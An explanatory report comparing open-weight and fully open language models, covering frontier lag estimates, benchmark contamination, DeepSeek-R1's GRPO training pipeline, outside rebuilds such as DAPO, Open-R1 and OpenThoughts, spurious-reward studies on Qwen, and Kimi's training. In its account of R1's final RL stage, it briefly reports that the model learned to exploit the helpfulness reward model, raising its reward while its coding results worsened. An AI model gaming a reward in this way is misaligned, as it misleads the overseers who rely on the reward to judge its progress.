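# Open weights and fully open recipes: what the success of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi shows

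## What open-weight and fully open releases contain, and how far behind they are

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their strongest models only as a service and don't release the weights. These models make up the closed frontier. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer withholds everything else. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and usually some copies saved partway through training. Three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), have brought open-weight models to within months of the closed frontier. Does their success show that a lab publishing everything could get as close?

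Journalists and analysts often call any model with downloadable weights "open source". But in *Open Language Models*, Nathan Lambert (2026) keeps that term for models that also come with their data and code. Lambert helped build Olmo, the best-known family of such models, at the research institute Ai2.

### How developers train a model

Developers first train a base model by having a neural network repeatedly predict the next piece of text across trillions of words of web pages, code and other writing. The base model can continue a document plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

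Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate example answers. People may write the examples, or another model, called the teacher, may produce them. Training on a teacher's answers is called distillation.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the model's probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

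Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems that a program can mark, such as a maths question with a known result or a coding task with tests, so it needs no example answers. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The developer needs a large stock of problems (the prompts) and the programs that mark the attempts (the graders), and nobody can recover either from the finished weights.

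A recipe is everything an outsider would need to repeat all this: data, prompts, graders, code, settings and the order of the stages.

### What is in a release

A release can have up to seven parts, and each gives an outsider something different to do.

- With the weights, an outsider can run the model on their own machines, test it and train it further.
- A technical report describes the methods. Readers can try those methods on their own data, but they cannot check how much of the result came from the developer's data.
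- Training code settles the many details that a report leaves vague.
- With the training data, researchers can look for the origin of a behaviour, search for leaked test questions, or change the mixture and train again.
- The prompts and graders make it possible to rerun the reinforcement learning stage.
- Intermediate checkpoints, the copies saved during training, show when an ability appeared. They also let a researcher start a new experiment from the middle of a run.
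- The licence sets out what people may legally do with the rest. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and Qwen Apache 2.0, both of which allow modification and sale, while Kimi K3 has a custom licence with conditions for large businesses. Courts have yet to test many of these terms, as Lambert points out.

Open-weight developers generally withhold the exact training data, the order in which the model saw it, and the complete training state needed to resume the run, according to *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University project that trained a small model and released the whole recipe. One of the project's experiments could not be run with only the finished weights of a model such as Qwen. The researchers continued training from the same halfway checkpoint in two ways. One version saw the remaining text in random order. The other moved from lower-rated to higher-rated text,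 and the researchers then averaged several of its late checkpoints. The second version still scored higher after both went through identical supervised fine-tuning on maths problems.

Repeating a model's training is expensive even when the release is fully open. The same researchers estimate that repeating the training of SmolLM3-3B, a small fully open model from the company Hugging Face, would cost about $719,000 in computing.

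The table follows Lambert's classification.

| Family | Developer | Weights | Training data | What an outsider lacks for a repeat run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Public | Withheld | The data and the full training code |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Public for many models; some are service-only | Withheld | The data and the full training code |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | Public | Withheld | The data and the full training code |
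| Nemotron | Nvidia | Public | Partly public | Some of the data |
| Olmo | Ai2 | Public | Public | Only the computing power |

Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the open-weight models of the French company Mistral also come without their training data, so the practice is not limited to China. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a check of sixteen notable open releases found none with the data recipe called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Exceptions exist outside that sample, and Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code.

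### How to count a lag in months

An open model is three months behind if a closed model first scored at least as high on a common scale three months ago. If O is the open model's score and C(s) is the best closed score by day s, the lag on day t is t minus the earliest s for which C(s) ≥ O.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models for releases since May 2024, using the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By then Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the highest score by a closed model to 368.

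Closed models' scores rise in steps, so a difference of a few points can change an open model's lag by months. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model whose weights came out on 1 December, scored 323, only 14 points below Kimi. But Ergo's lag on 3 December was 177 days, because Claude Fable 5 had reached that level in June.

Several earlier flagships were roughly two to six months behind on the same scale: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. These three lags show no obvious trend. Raschka adds that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case all of these lags are underestimates.

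### The estimates

The lag measured on a single day depends heavily on which models came out that week. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and got four months. On its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points below the best closed one, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

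The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Index scores carry error, so Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled test results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. An Epoch AI analysis from October 2025 had found a lag of three months and about 7 points for the period since January 2023. The increase from three months to four is smaller than the two-month difference between the rules, so it is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

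Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, put the gap at about six months in February and thought it was holding steady. He based this judgement on following the field, not on a formula. Although he is one of the best-known advocates of open models, he finds the recurring excitement about their catching up overblown and expects the best of them to keep trailing by six to nine months. He is also somewhat surprised that the gap is so small, given how much more computing power and data the three big American labs have.

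*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, gives a more hopeful picture. It splits the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. The time roughly halved from era to era. OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of models that reason at length, kept its lead for about eight and a half months. Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of models that work as agents, kept its lead for 4.8 months, until Kimi K2.6 passed it in April 2026.

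The two views are compatible, because catch-up times can shrink while the distance to the current frontier stays the same. SemiAnalysis measured how fast a particular advance spreads, and closed labs keep releasing new models in the meantime. Anthropic, for example, had already released Opus 4.7 by the day Kimi K2.6 came out.

The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task, in human working hours, that an AI agent can complete half the time. Mozilla used METR's data to compute a lag of about 4.4 months for open models. The lag looks somewhat longer in cybersecurity. An October 2026 study in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from a previous six to ten.

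As of early December 2026, the leading open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a lag of 93 days by Raschka's count. Lambert (2026) counts lags as Raschka does in *Podcast #21*, which was recorded as Ergo came out. On the newest version of Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Intelligence Index, he put Ergo at about 38 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro somewhere in the low 40s, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, perhaps in the low 30s. He considers Ergo the best American open-weight model in some time.

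Rankings on that index change quickly. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Newer closed models such as Fable 5.2 probably explain much of the change, though Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests between versions.

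### Why public tests may flatter open models

Most of these scales rely on benchmarks whose questions are public, so test questions can end up in the training data. A developer can also train on tasks that closely resemble a test without using the test itself, which Cloutier and colleagues note is easy to do with reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the group's own composite score, but they kept using Fable for their daily work, partly because it has better tools and partly because they do not trust benchmarks to represent that work.

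Closed labs can do all of this too, but open-weight developers may do more of it. Epoch AI considers this a plausible reason for open-weight developers' weaker results on private benchmarks. Lambert describes a crowded open-weight market in which developers compete mainly on the popular benchmarks of the day. He thinks the leading American labs have a better sense of which abilities matter in practice.

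A US government test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how large the effect might be. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model on nine benchmarks it had committed to in advance and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on OTIS-AIME-2025, a public set of competition maths problems, but lost by 44% to 60% on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. To combine the nine results, CAISI gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and modelled the chance of success as σ(θ − δ), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Opus 4.6 came out about 200 points ahead on the resulting scale, which means its odds of solving a given task are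 roughly three times those of V4 Pro.

A faulty setup can also lower an open model's score, since the tester has to install the model or rent it from a hosting company. CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results, so a faulty setup is an unlikely explanation here.

Some of the gap between two months and eight may come from which skills a developer works on and chooses to report, rather than from leaked questions. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI describes as public, scoring an estimated 32% against 46% for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's report did not include that benchmark.

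Other models show the same pattern. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed that model, released in June, level with GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. A wider comparison in 2026, across 17 benchmarks, put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The private and public tests also covered different subjects, which may explain part of the difference.

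Outsiders can at least search a fully open model's training data for the test questions, but for DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi they have to infer contamination from the scores.

None of the estimates above measures how far behind fully open models are. Epoch uses the best open-weight model on each day, whatever its developer withheld, and Raschka's latest figures are for models from Moonshot and Amazon. These estimates would be the same whether the best fully open model were just behind Kimi K3.1 Pro or a year behind it.

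## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: a published method without its data

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model about as good at maths as OpenAI's o1, with a paper on how it had trained the model. DeepSeek did not release the training data, but the paper was detailed enough for outside groups to start reproducing R1's training almost at once. Their results, compared with R1's, are good evidence of how useful a published method is without its data.

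### The base model and its cost

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, with many parallel sub-networks, and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of them. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

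The final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives the widely repeated figure of $5.576 million. DeepSeek points out that this leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying a cluster of 2,048 chips instead of renting one.

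Post-training accounted for only 5,000 of V3's GPU hours. Turning the base model into R1 took another 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the same hourly price, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That is about a twentieth of the cost of V3, so anyone who starts from the downloadable V3-Base weights avoids most of the training cost.

### Scores at the time

The scores below are in per cent and are now history. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, gets 90.1% on GPQA Diamond, where R1 got 71.5%.

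| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths, mostly easier) | 74.6 | 78.3 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
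| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports, because it had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China.

V3 and R1 share a base model, so the rise on AIME from V3's 39.2% to R1's 79.8% came from post-training. V3's score was itself partly due to reasoning training, because DeepSeek had distilled an R1-series model into it. Leaked test questions probably explain little of R1's result, since R1 also solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, which was held after R1 was trained. o1 solved 80%.

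### How GRPO works

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of G attempts, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ. GRPO then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, and Aᵢ is called the advantage. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two are correct. The rewards are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

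Training then changes the weights to raise the average, over the group, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·D

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Raising ρᵢ increases the objective when the advantage is positive, and lowering it does so when the advantage is negative. The clip function limits how much a single update can gain this way. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek kept both limits loose. It set β to 0.001, replaced the reference copy every 400 steps and, in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, set ε to 10.

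If all eight attempts at a question are correct, or all eight are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that question. A well-chosen set of questions is therefore valuable, because each must be hard enough that the model sometimes fails and easy enough that it sometimes succeeds.

The older standard algorithm, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computing. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so the choice of algorithm is probably not the main reason for R1's success.

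### R1's training, step by step

1. **R1-Zero.** DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to V3-Base, without any example answers. Each of the 10,400 steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. A program rewarded correct final answers and the required layout. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the answers grew longer as the model began to check and revise its work. But they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.
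2. **First SFT.** DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples.
3. **Reasoning RL.** The fine-tuned model went through GRPO on reasoning problems. An extra reward for staying in one language made the answers more readable, at a slight cost in coding performance in a smaller test.
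4. **Second SFT.** The model from the third step wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, partly from V3's post-training data. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all 800,000.
5. **Final RL.** The last 1,700 steps mixed reasoning problems with general requests. For the general requests, reward models trained to judge helpfulness and safety gave the scores. DeepSeek used these only in the final 400 steps, because with longer training the model learned to exploit the helpfulness scorer: its reward kept rising while its programming results got worse.

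| After step | AIME 2024 | IFEval (following exact instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (answers preferred by an AI judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| 2. First SFT | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| 3. Reasoning RL | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| 4. Second SFT | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| 5. Final RL | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was already within two points of the finished model on AIME. The other four steps mostly turned a good problem-solver into a usable assistant, and they relied heavily on example answers and reward models.

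DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. The version built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without distillation. For a small model, distillation from a stronger one worked much better than reinforcement learning alone and took far less compute.

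### What DeepSeek published and what it withheld

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models, along with code for running them. The current version of the paper gives the main training settings, the reward rules and the size of each dataset. The reinforcement learning stages used about 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, plus a larger set of general requests. The paper also describes two failed approaches, grading each step of a solution and searching through a tree of partial answers.

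DeepSeek did not release V3's training text, the full sets of questions and tests, the training code or the data behind its reward models. For helpfulness, that data consisted of pairs of answers that V3 had judged. The R1 paper prints three of the 800,000 SFT examples in full. Its January 2026 version also announces the public release of the SFT and reinforcement learning data, but the web address is an unfilled "xxx".

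Much of the detail came with the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its supplement added the dataset sizes and the $294,000 cost. After reviewers commented, the team also clarified what kinds of data it had used and said more about safety, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, welcomed the publication as a precedent and argued that without such openness it is very hard to judge whether a model is risky.

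The added material describes V3's training text as ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models, but that some of the web pages contained many of those models' answers, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Others claim that DeepSeek trained on American models' outputs on purpose. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the data, and DeepSeek discloses little about how it collects that data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found no public name for the company's web crawler and gave DeepSeek no credit for disclosing its use of customer data in training.

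The *DeepSeek-R1* paper attributes the model's reasoning ability to hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough computing power. By that account, the questions and their tests are among the most valuable things DeepSeek withheld.

### What happened when outsiders tried to rebuild it

The three best-known projects worked with much smaller models instead of trying to retrain the 671-billion-parameter one, and compared their results with DeepSeek's own small models.

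*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is the closest rebuild of the reinforcement learning stage. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B, the base model DeepSeek had used for its 47% result, and trained it on about 17,000 maths problems. With plain GRPO, the model scored only 30% on AIME 2024. The team then made four changes to the algorithm, including skipping questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. With these changes, the model reached 50% in half as many steps as DeepSeek's. The team released both the code and the problems.

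AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a lead of three points over DeepSeek is about one problem. The 20-point improvement over plain GRPO is more informative. Researchers who had the formula and the same base model still fell well short at first, presumably because the paper left out important details, but they found good enough substitutes within about two months.

Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out to rebuild the missing parts of R1's pipeline, beginning with the distilled models. It collected about 350,000 R1-generated solutions to problems in maths, programming and science, and used them to fine-tune a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The resulting model scored about 53% on AIME 2024, against 51% for DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter model in the same tests, but was a few points behind on MATH-500. The project had therefore made a public replacement for DeepSeek's private training examples,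 at least for a model of this size. R1's public weights made this possible.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions and filter answers, then built a public set of 1.2 million examples. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, as the teacher. The finished model exceeded their target, scoring 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 was the stronger model. The comparison with DeepSeek's model is not quite even, since the group had 50% more examples than DeepSeek and several more months to work.

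These projects rebuilt parts of the method in the open and improved on it in places, but they did not rebuild the model. All of them relied on weights whose training data nobody outside the developer has seen. DAPO needed only a Qwen base model, but later experiments suggest that some of the gains from reinforcement learning depend on that base. Open-R1 and OpenThoughts also needed a teacher model whose training data is undisclosed. The projects' success is good evidence that outsiders can do reasoning training in public on small models once someone else has trained a strong base model, but much weaker evidence that they could have produced R1 from scratch.

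### From one pipeline to many specialists

DeepSeek's recipe has since become harder to copy. According to the Interconnects conversation *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, DeepSeek built V3.2, released in December 2025, by first training six specialist models with reinforcement learning. It then used SFT to distil them into one model and trained that model with a single round of GRPO on a mixture of tasks.

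V4 followed in April 2026. Its larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek again trained specialist models in areas such as maths, programming and agent work, using SFT and then GRPO for each. But it replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains.

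In this technique, the student generates its own answer to a question, and the specialist for that subject acts as the teacher. At each token, the teacher computes its own probabilities for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. This corrects mistakes the student actually makes, whereas ordinary distillation trains it only on text the teacher wrote. It also provides a signal at every token, while GRPO gives one reward for a whole attempt. DeepSeek writes the loss as L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ·D_KL(π_θ ∥ π_Eᵢ), where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is teacher i, D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and wᵢ is the weight given to that teacher. V4 had more than ten teachers.

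Lambert and Timbers see two main reasons for the change. Training one model on maths, programming and agent tasks together eventually improves one ability at the expense of another. Training specialist models also lets a large company divide the work between teams. Ai2, which has fewer people, kept to a simpler sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR for Olmo 3.

The idea spread quickly. Interconnects traces it to a model that the Chinese company Xiaomi released in January 2026. By the summer, the Korean company Upstage had used it to merge twelve specialists (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026). *Motif 3* (2026), the report on another Korean model, describes a version with seven specialists that needs less compute because it checks only the teacher's probability for the token the student chose. DeepSeek avoided this shortcut because it often makes training unstable.

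Copying V4's use of the technique would be much harder. The report does not list all the teachers or weights wᵢ, beyond a remark that the weights usually depend on each expert's importance. The balance between subjects probably matters, since *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) proposes a way to rescale the feedback from each subject to a similar size. For tasks that no program can check, V4 graded answers against written criteria that DeepSeek has not published. V4's agent training also ran on a system that can manage hundreds of thousands of isolated test computers at once.

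The V4 report describes the base model's data in a few paragraphs, mostly by category, such as web pages, code, maths and long documents. It gives even less detail about the post-training data. Outsiders know that DeepSeek used about 26,000 maths questions for R1, but the V4 report gives no such counts for any of its specialist models.

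## Qwen and Kimi: undisclosed data and the dispute over distillation

All three of the best-known R1 rebuilds started from a Qwen model. Lambert and Brand say in *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, that much of language-model research is now designed around small Qwen models. Alibaba doesn't publish the training data for those models, and two research groups found in 2025 that this can make a worthless training signal look like a good one.

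### How Alibaba trained Qwen3

Alibaba released Qwen3 in spring 2025 as a family of eight open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. It trained them on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, twice as much text as it used for Qwen2.5, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The report lists the kinds of text (code, science and maths, reasoning tasks, books, multilingual and synthetic text) but not the sources.

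Trillions of those tokens came from Alibaba's older models. One Qwen2.5 model extracted text from PDF documents and another cleaned it. Others generated textbooks, questions with answers, and code. Outsiders can download Qwen2.5 and try the same thing, but without Alibaba's documents and prompts they would get a different dataset. The team also labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety, and chose the data mixture by training many small trial models.

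The two largest models of their kind, with 235 billion and 32 billion parameters, went through four stages of post-training:

1. Alibaba collected problems with known answers or tests and dropped any that Qwen2.5-72B could solve without reasoning at length. QwQ-32B wrote solutions, and the team filtered out wrong answers, lucky guesses and repetition. It kept this first round of SFT deliberately small, to leave room for improvement in the next stage.
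2. Reinforcement learning with GRPO followed, on only 3,995 problems. Each had to be as hard as possible while still being learnable for the model from stage 1. In 170 steps the largest model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.
3. A second round of SFT mixed long reasoning with direct answers, so that users can switch the reasoning on or off.
4. The last round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task. Fixed rules scored some answers, Qwen2.5-72B compared others with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the rest.

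Alibaba skipped these four stages for the six smaller models. It first trained them on answers from the larger models, then used on-policy distillation, as DeepSeek later did for V4. This took a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage method and gave better results.

With reasoning on, the largest Qwen3 model scored 81.5% on AIME 2025, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1 and 86.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was weaker than both at science, scoring 71.1% on GPQA Diamond against 78.0% for o1 and 84.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

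Repeating stage 2 would require the same 3,995 problems. Alibaba explains how it chose them, but the choice depended on which problems one particular model could almost solve, so anyone applying the same rules to another model would end up with different problems.

Alibaba has usually withheld even the weights of its largest models and offered them as a paid service, as Lambert points out in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. In July 2026, however, the company announced that the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 would be open-weight.

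### Random rewards and remembered questions

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues, including Lambert, used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. When they tried meaningless rewards on Llama 3 and Ai2's OLMo 2, they often got no improvement.

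Their explanation starts with GRPO's clip function. Random rewards cancel out on average, but the clip affects tokens differently depending on their probability. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with ε = 0.2. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the new probability can reach either. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has an effect. Over many steps, this strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write.

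Shao and colleagues identified one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math: the model writes a program to work through a maths problem, without running it. Training with meaningless rewards increased the frequency of this habit from 65% to more than 90%. Other model families may lack a habit that helps so much.

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included the test questions. They gave each model the first 60% of a question and counted how often it produced the rest word for word.

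| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only that first part. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model, it answered 2% correctly. This pattern is hard to explain unless MATH-500 questions had leaked.

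Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems the model cannot have seen before, and repeated the reinforcement learning on those. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math until it outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly wrecked its performance. The group concludes that leaked questions are the main reason random rewards seemed to work.

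The memorisation is well established, but it probably doesn't explain all of the gain. Long arithmetic is a different skill from competition maths, so the habits that random rewards strengthen might help with one and not the other. Qwen's base models also do much worse on MATH-500 when the question comes in the standard chat layout, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement came from the model getting used to that layout. In a related complaint, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu say the scores reported for untrained models in a list of reinforcement learning papers, starting with *Spurious Rewards*, don't match the official ones.

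Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that meaningless rewards can help even without leaked questions. They believe that their training problems don't overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's data because none of their datasets is among the sources listed for that model, but they couldn't check the data itself. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead attributes the gains to particular layers of the network that retrieve memorised answers. However, its test counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also be true of a question the model had learned to solve. With OLMo, researchers can settle such arguments by searching the training text.

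These results cast doubt on much published work on reinforcement learning. A method that raises Qwen2.5's score on an old maths test may have taught the model nothing, so researchers should also test new methods on other model families and on fresh questions. The results of the R1 rebuilds remain fairly credible. DAPO used AIME 2024, which the smaller Qwen models have partly memorised, so its score may be somewhat too high, but its lead over plain GRPO should be less affected because both runs started from the same base model. OpenThoughts reported its main result on AIME 2025, where Wu and colleagues found no word-for-word recall.

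Only correct rewards worked on problems the model could not have memorised, so the experiments do not show that RLVR itself is an illusion.

### Kimi, from K2 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, and a design close to DeepSeek-V3's. The report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes parts of the training precisely enough to copy. Moonshot used an optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) called Muon, which helps the model learn more from each token than the usual choice but tends to become unstable. In a trial run, the scores that determine how strongly one token attends to another rose above 1,000. So after each update, Moonshot checked the largest score S in every attention head, a small unit of the network. If S was above 100, it multiplied each of the two weight matrices that produce the score by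 √(100/S). For a score of 400, this halves both matrices and brings the score back to 100. With this fix, Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the training loss.

Moonshot describes the training data much more loosely. The data covers web text, code, maths and general knowledge, and Moonshot had a language model rewrite some of the best text in different styles. In a test, an early version of K2 scored 23.8% on a set of factual questions after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten rewritten versions. A lab that is running out of good text can try this too, but it has to find its own text to rewrite.

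K2's main strength was agent work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Ordinary text contains few examples of this, so Moonshot built a system that generated tools, agents and tasks, recorded the agents at work in simulated and real environments, and checked whether the results were correct. In the reinforcement learning that followed, programs scored tasks with checkable results, and K2 judged its own answers to more open-ended requests against written criteria.

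The finished K2 model fixed 65.8% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified and scored 49.5% on AIME 2025 without extended reasoning. On the same AIME test, Qwen3's largest model scored 24.7% with reasoning switched off, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 7.6%. Moonshot claimed that K2 beat most closed models used without extended reasoning and narrowed the gap to Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet. K2 came fifth overall and first among open models in a public ranking based on users' votes.

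Moonshot released the base model and the finished one. To rebuild the model, outsiders would also need the training text, the generated tool-use examples, the reinforcement learning tasks and the full training code. The tasks may be the hardest to replace, since each kind needs its own working environment.

Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Moonshot reports that changes to the architecture, data and training let the model get about 2.5 times as much out of its computing power as K2 did. In *Kimi K3* (2026), the company reports that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beat every other model in the comparison. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability in real work. Brand, of the AI company Prime Intellect,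 found that K3 wrote simpler and more readable code than OpenAI's models but missed unusual cases that they caught.

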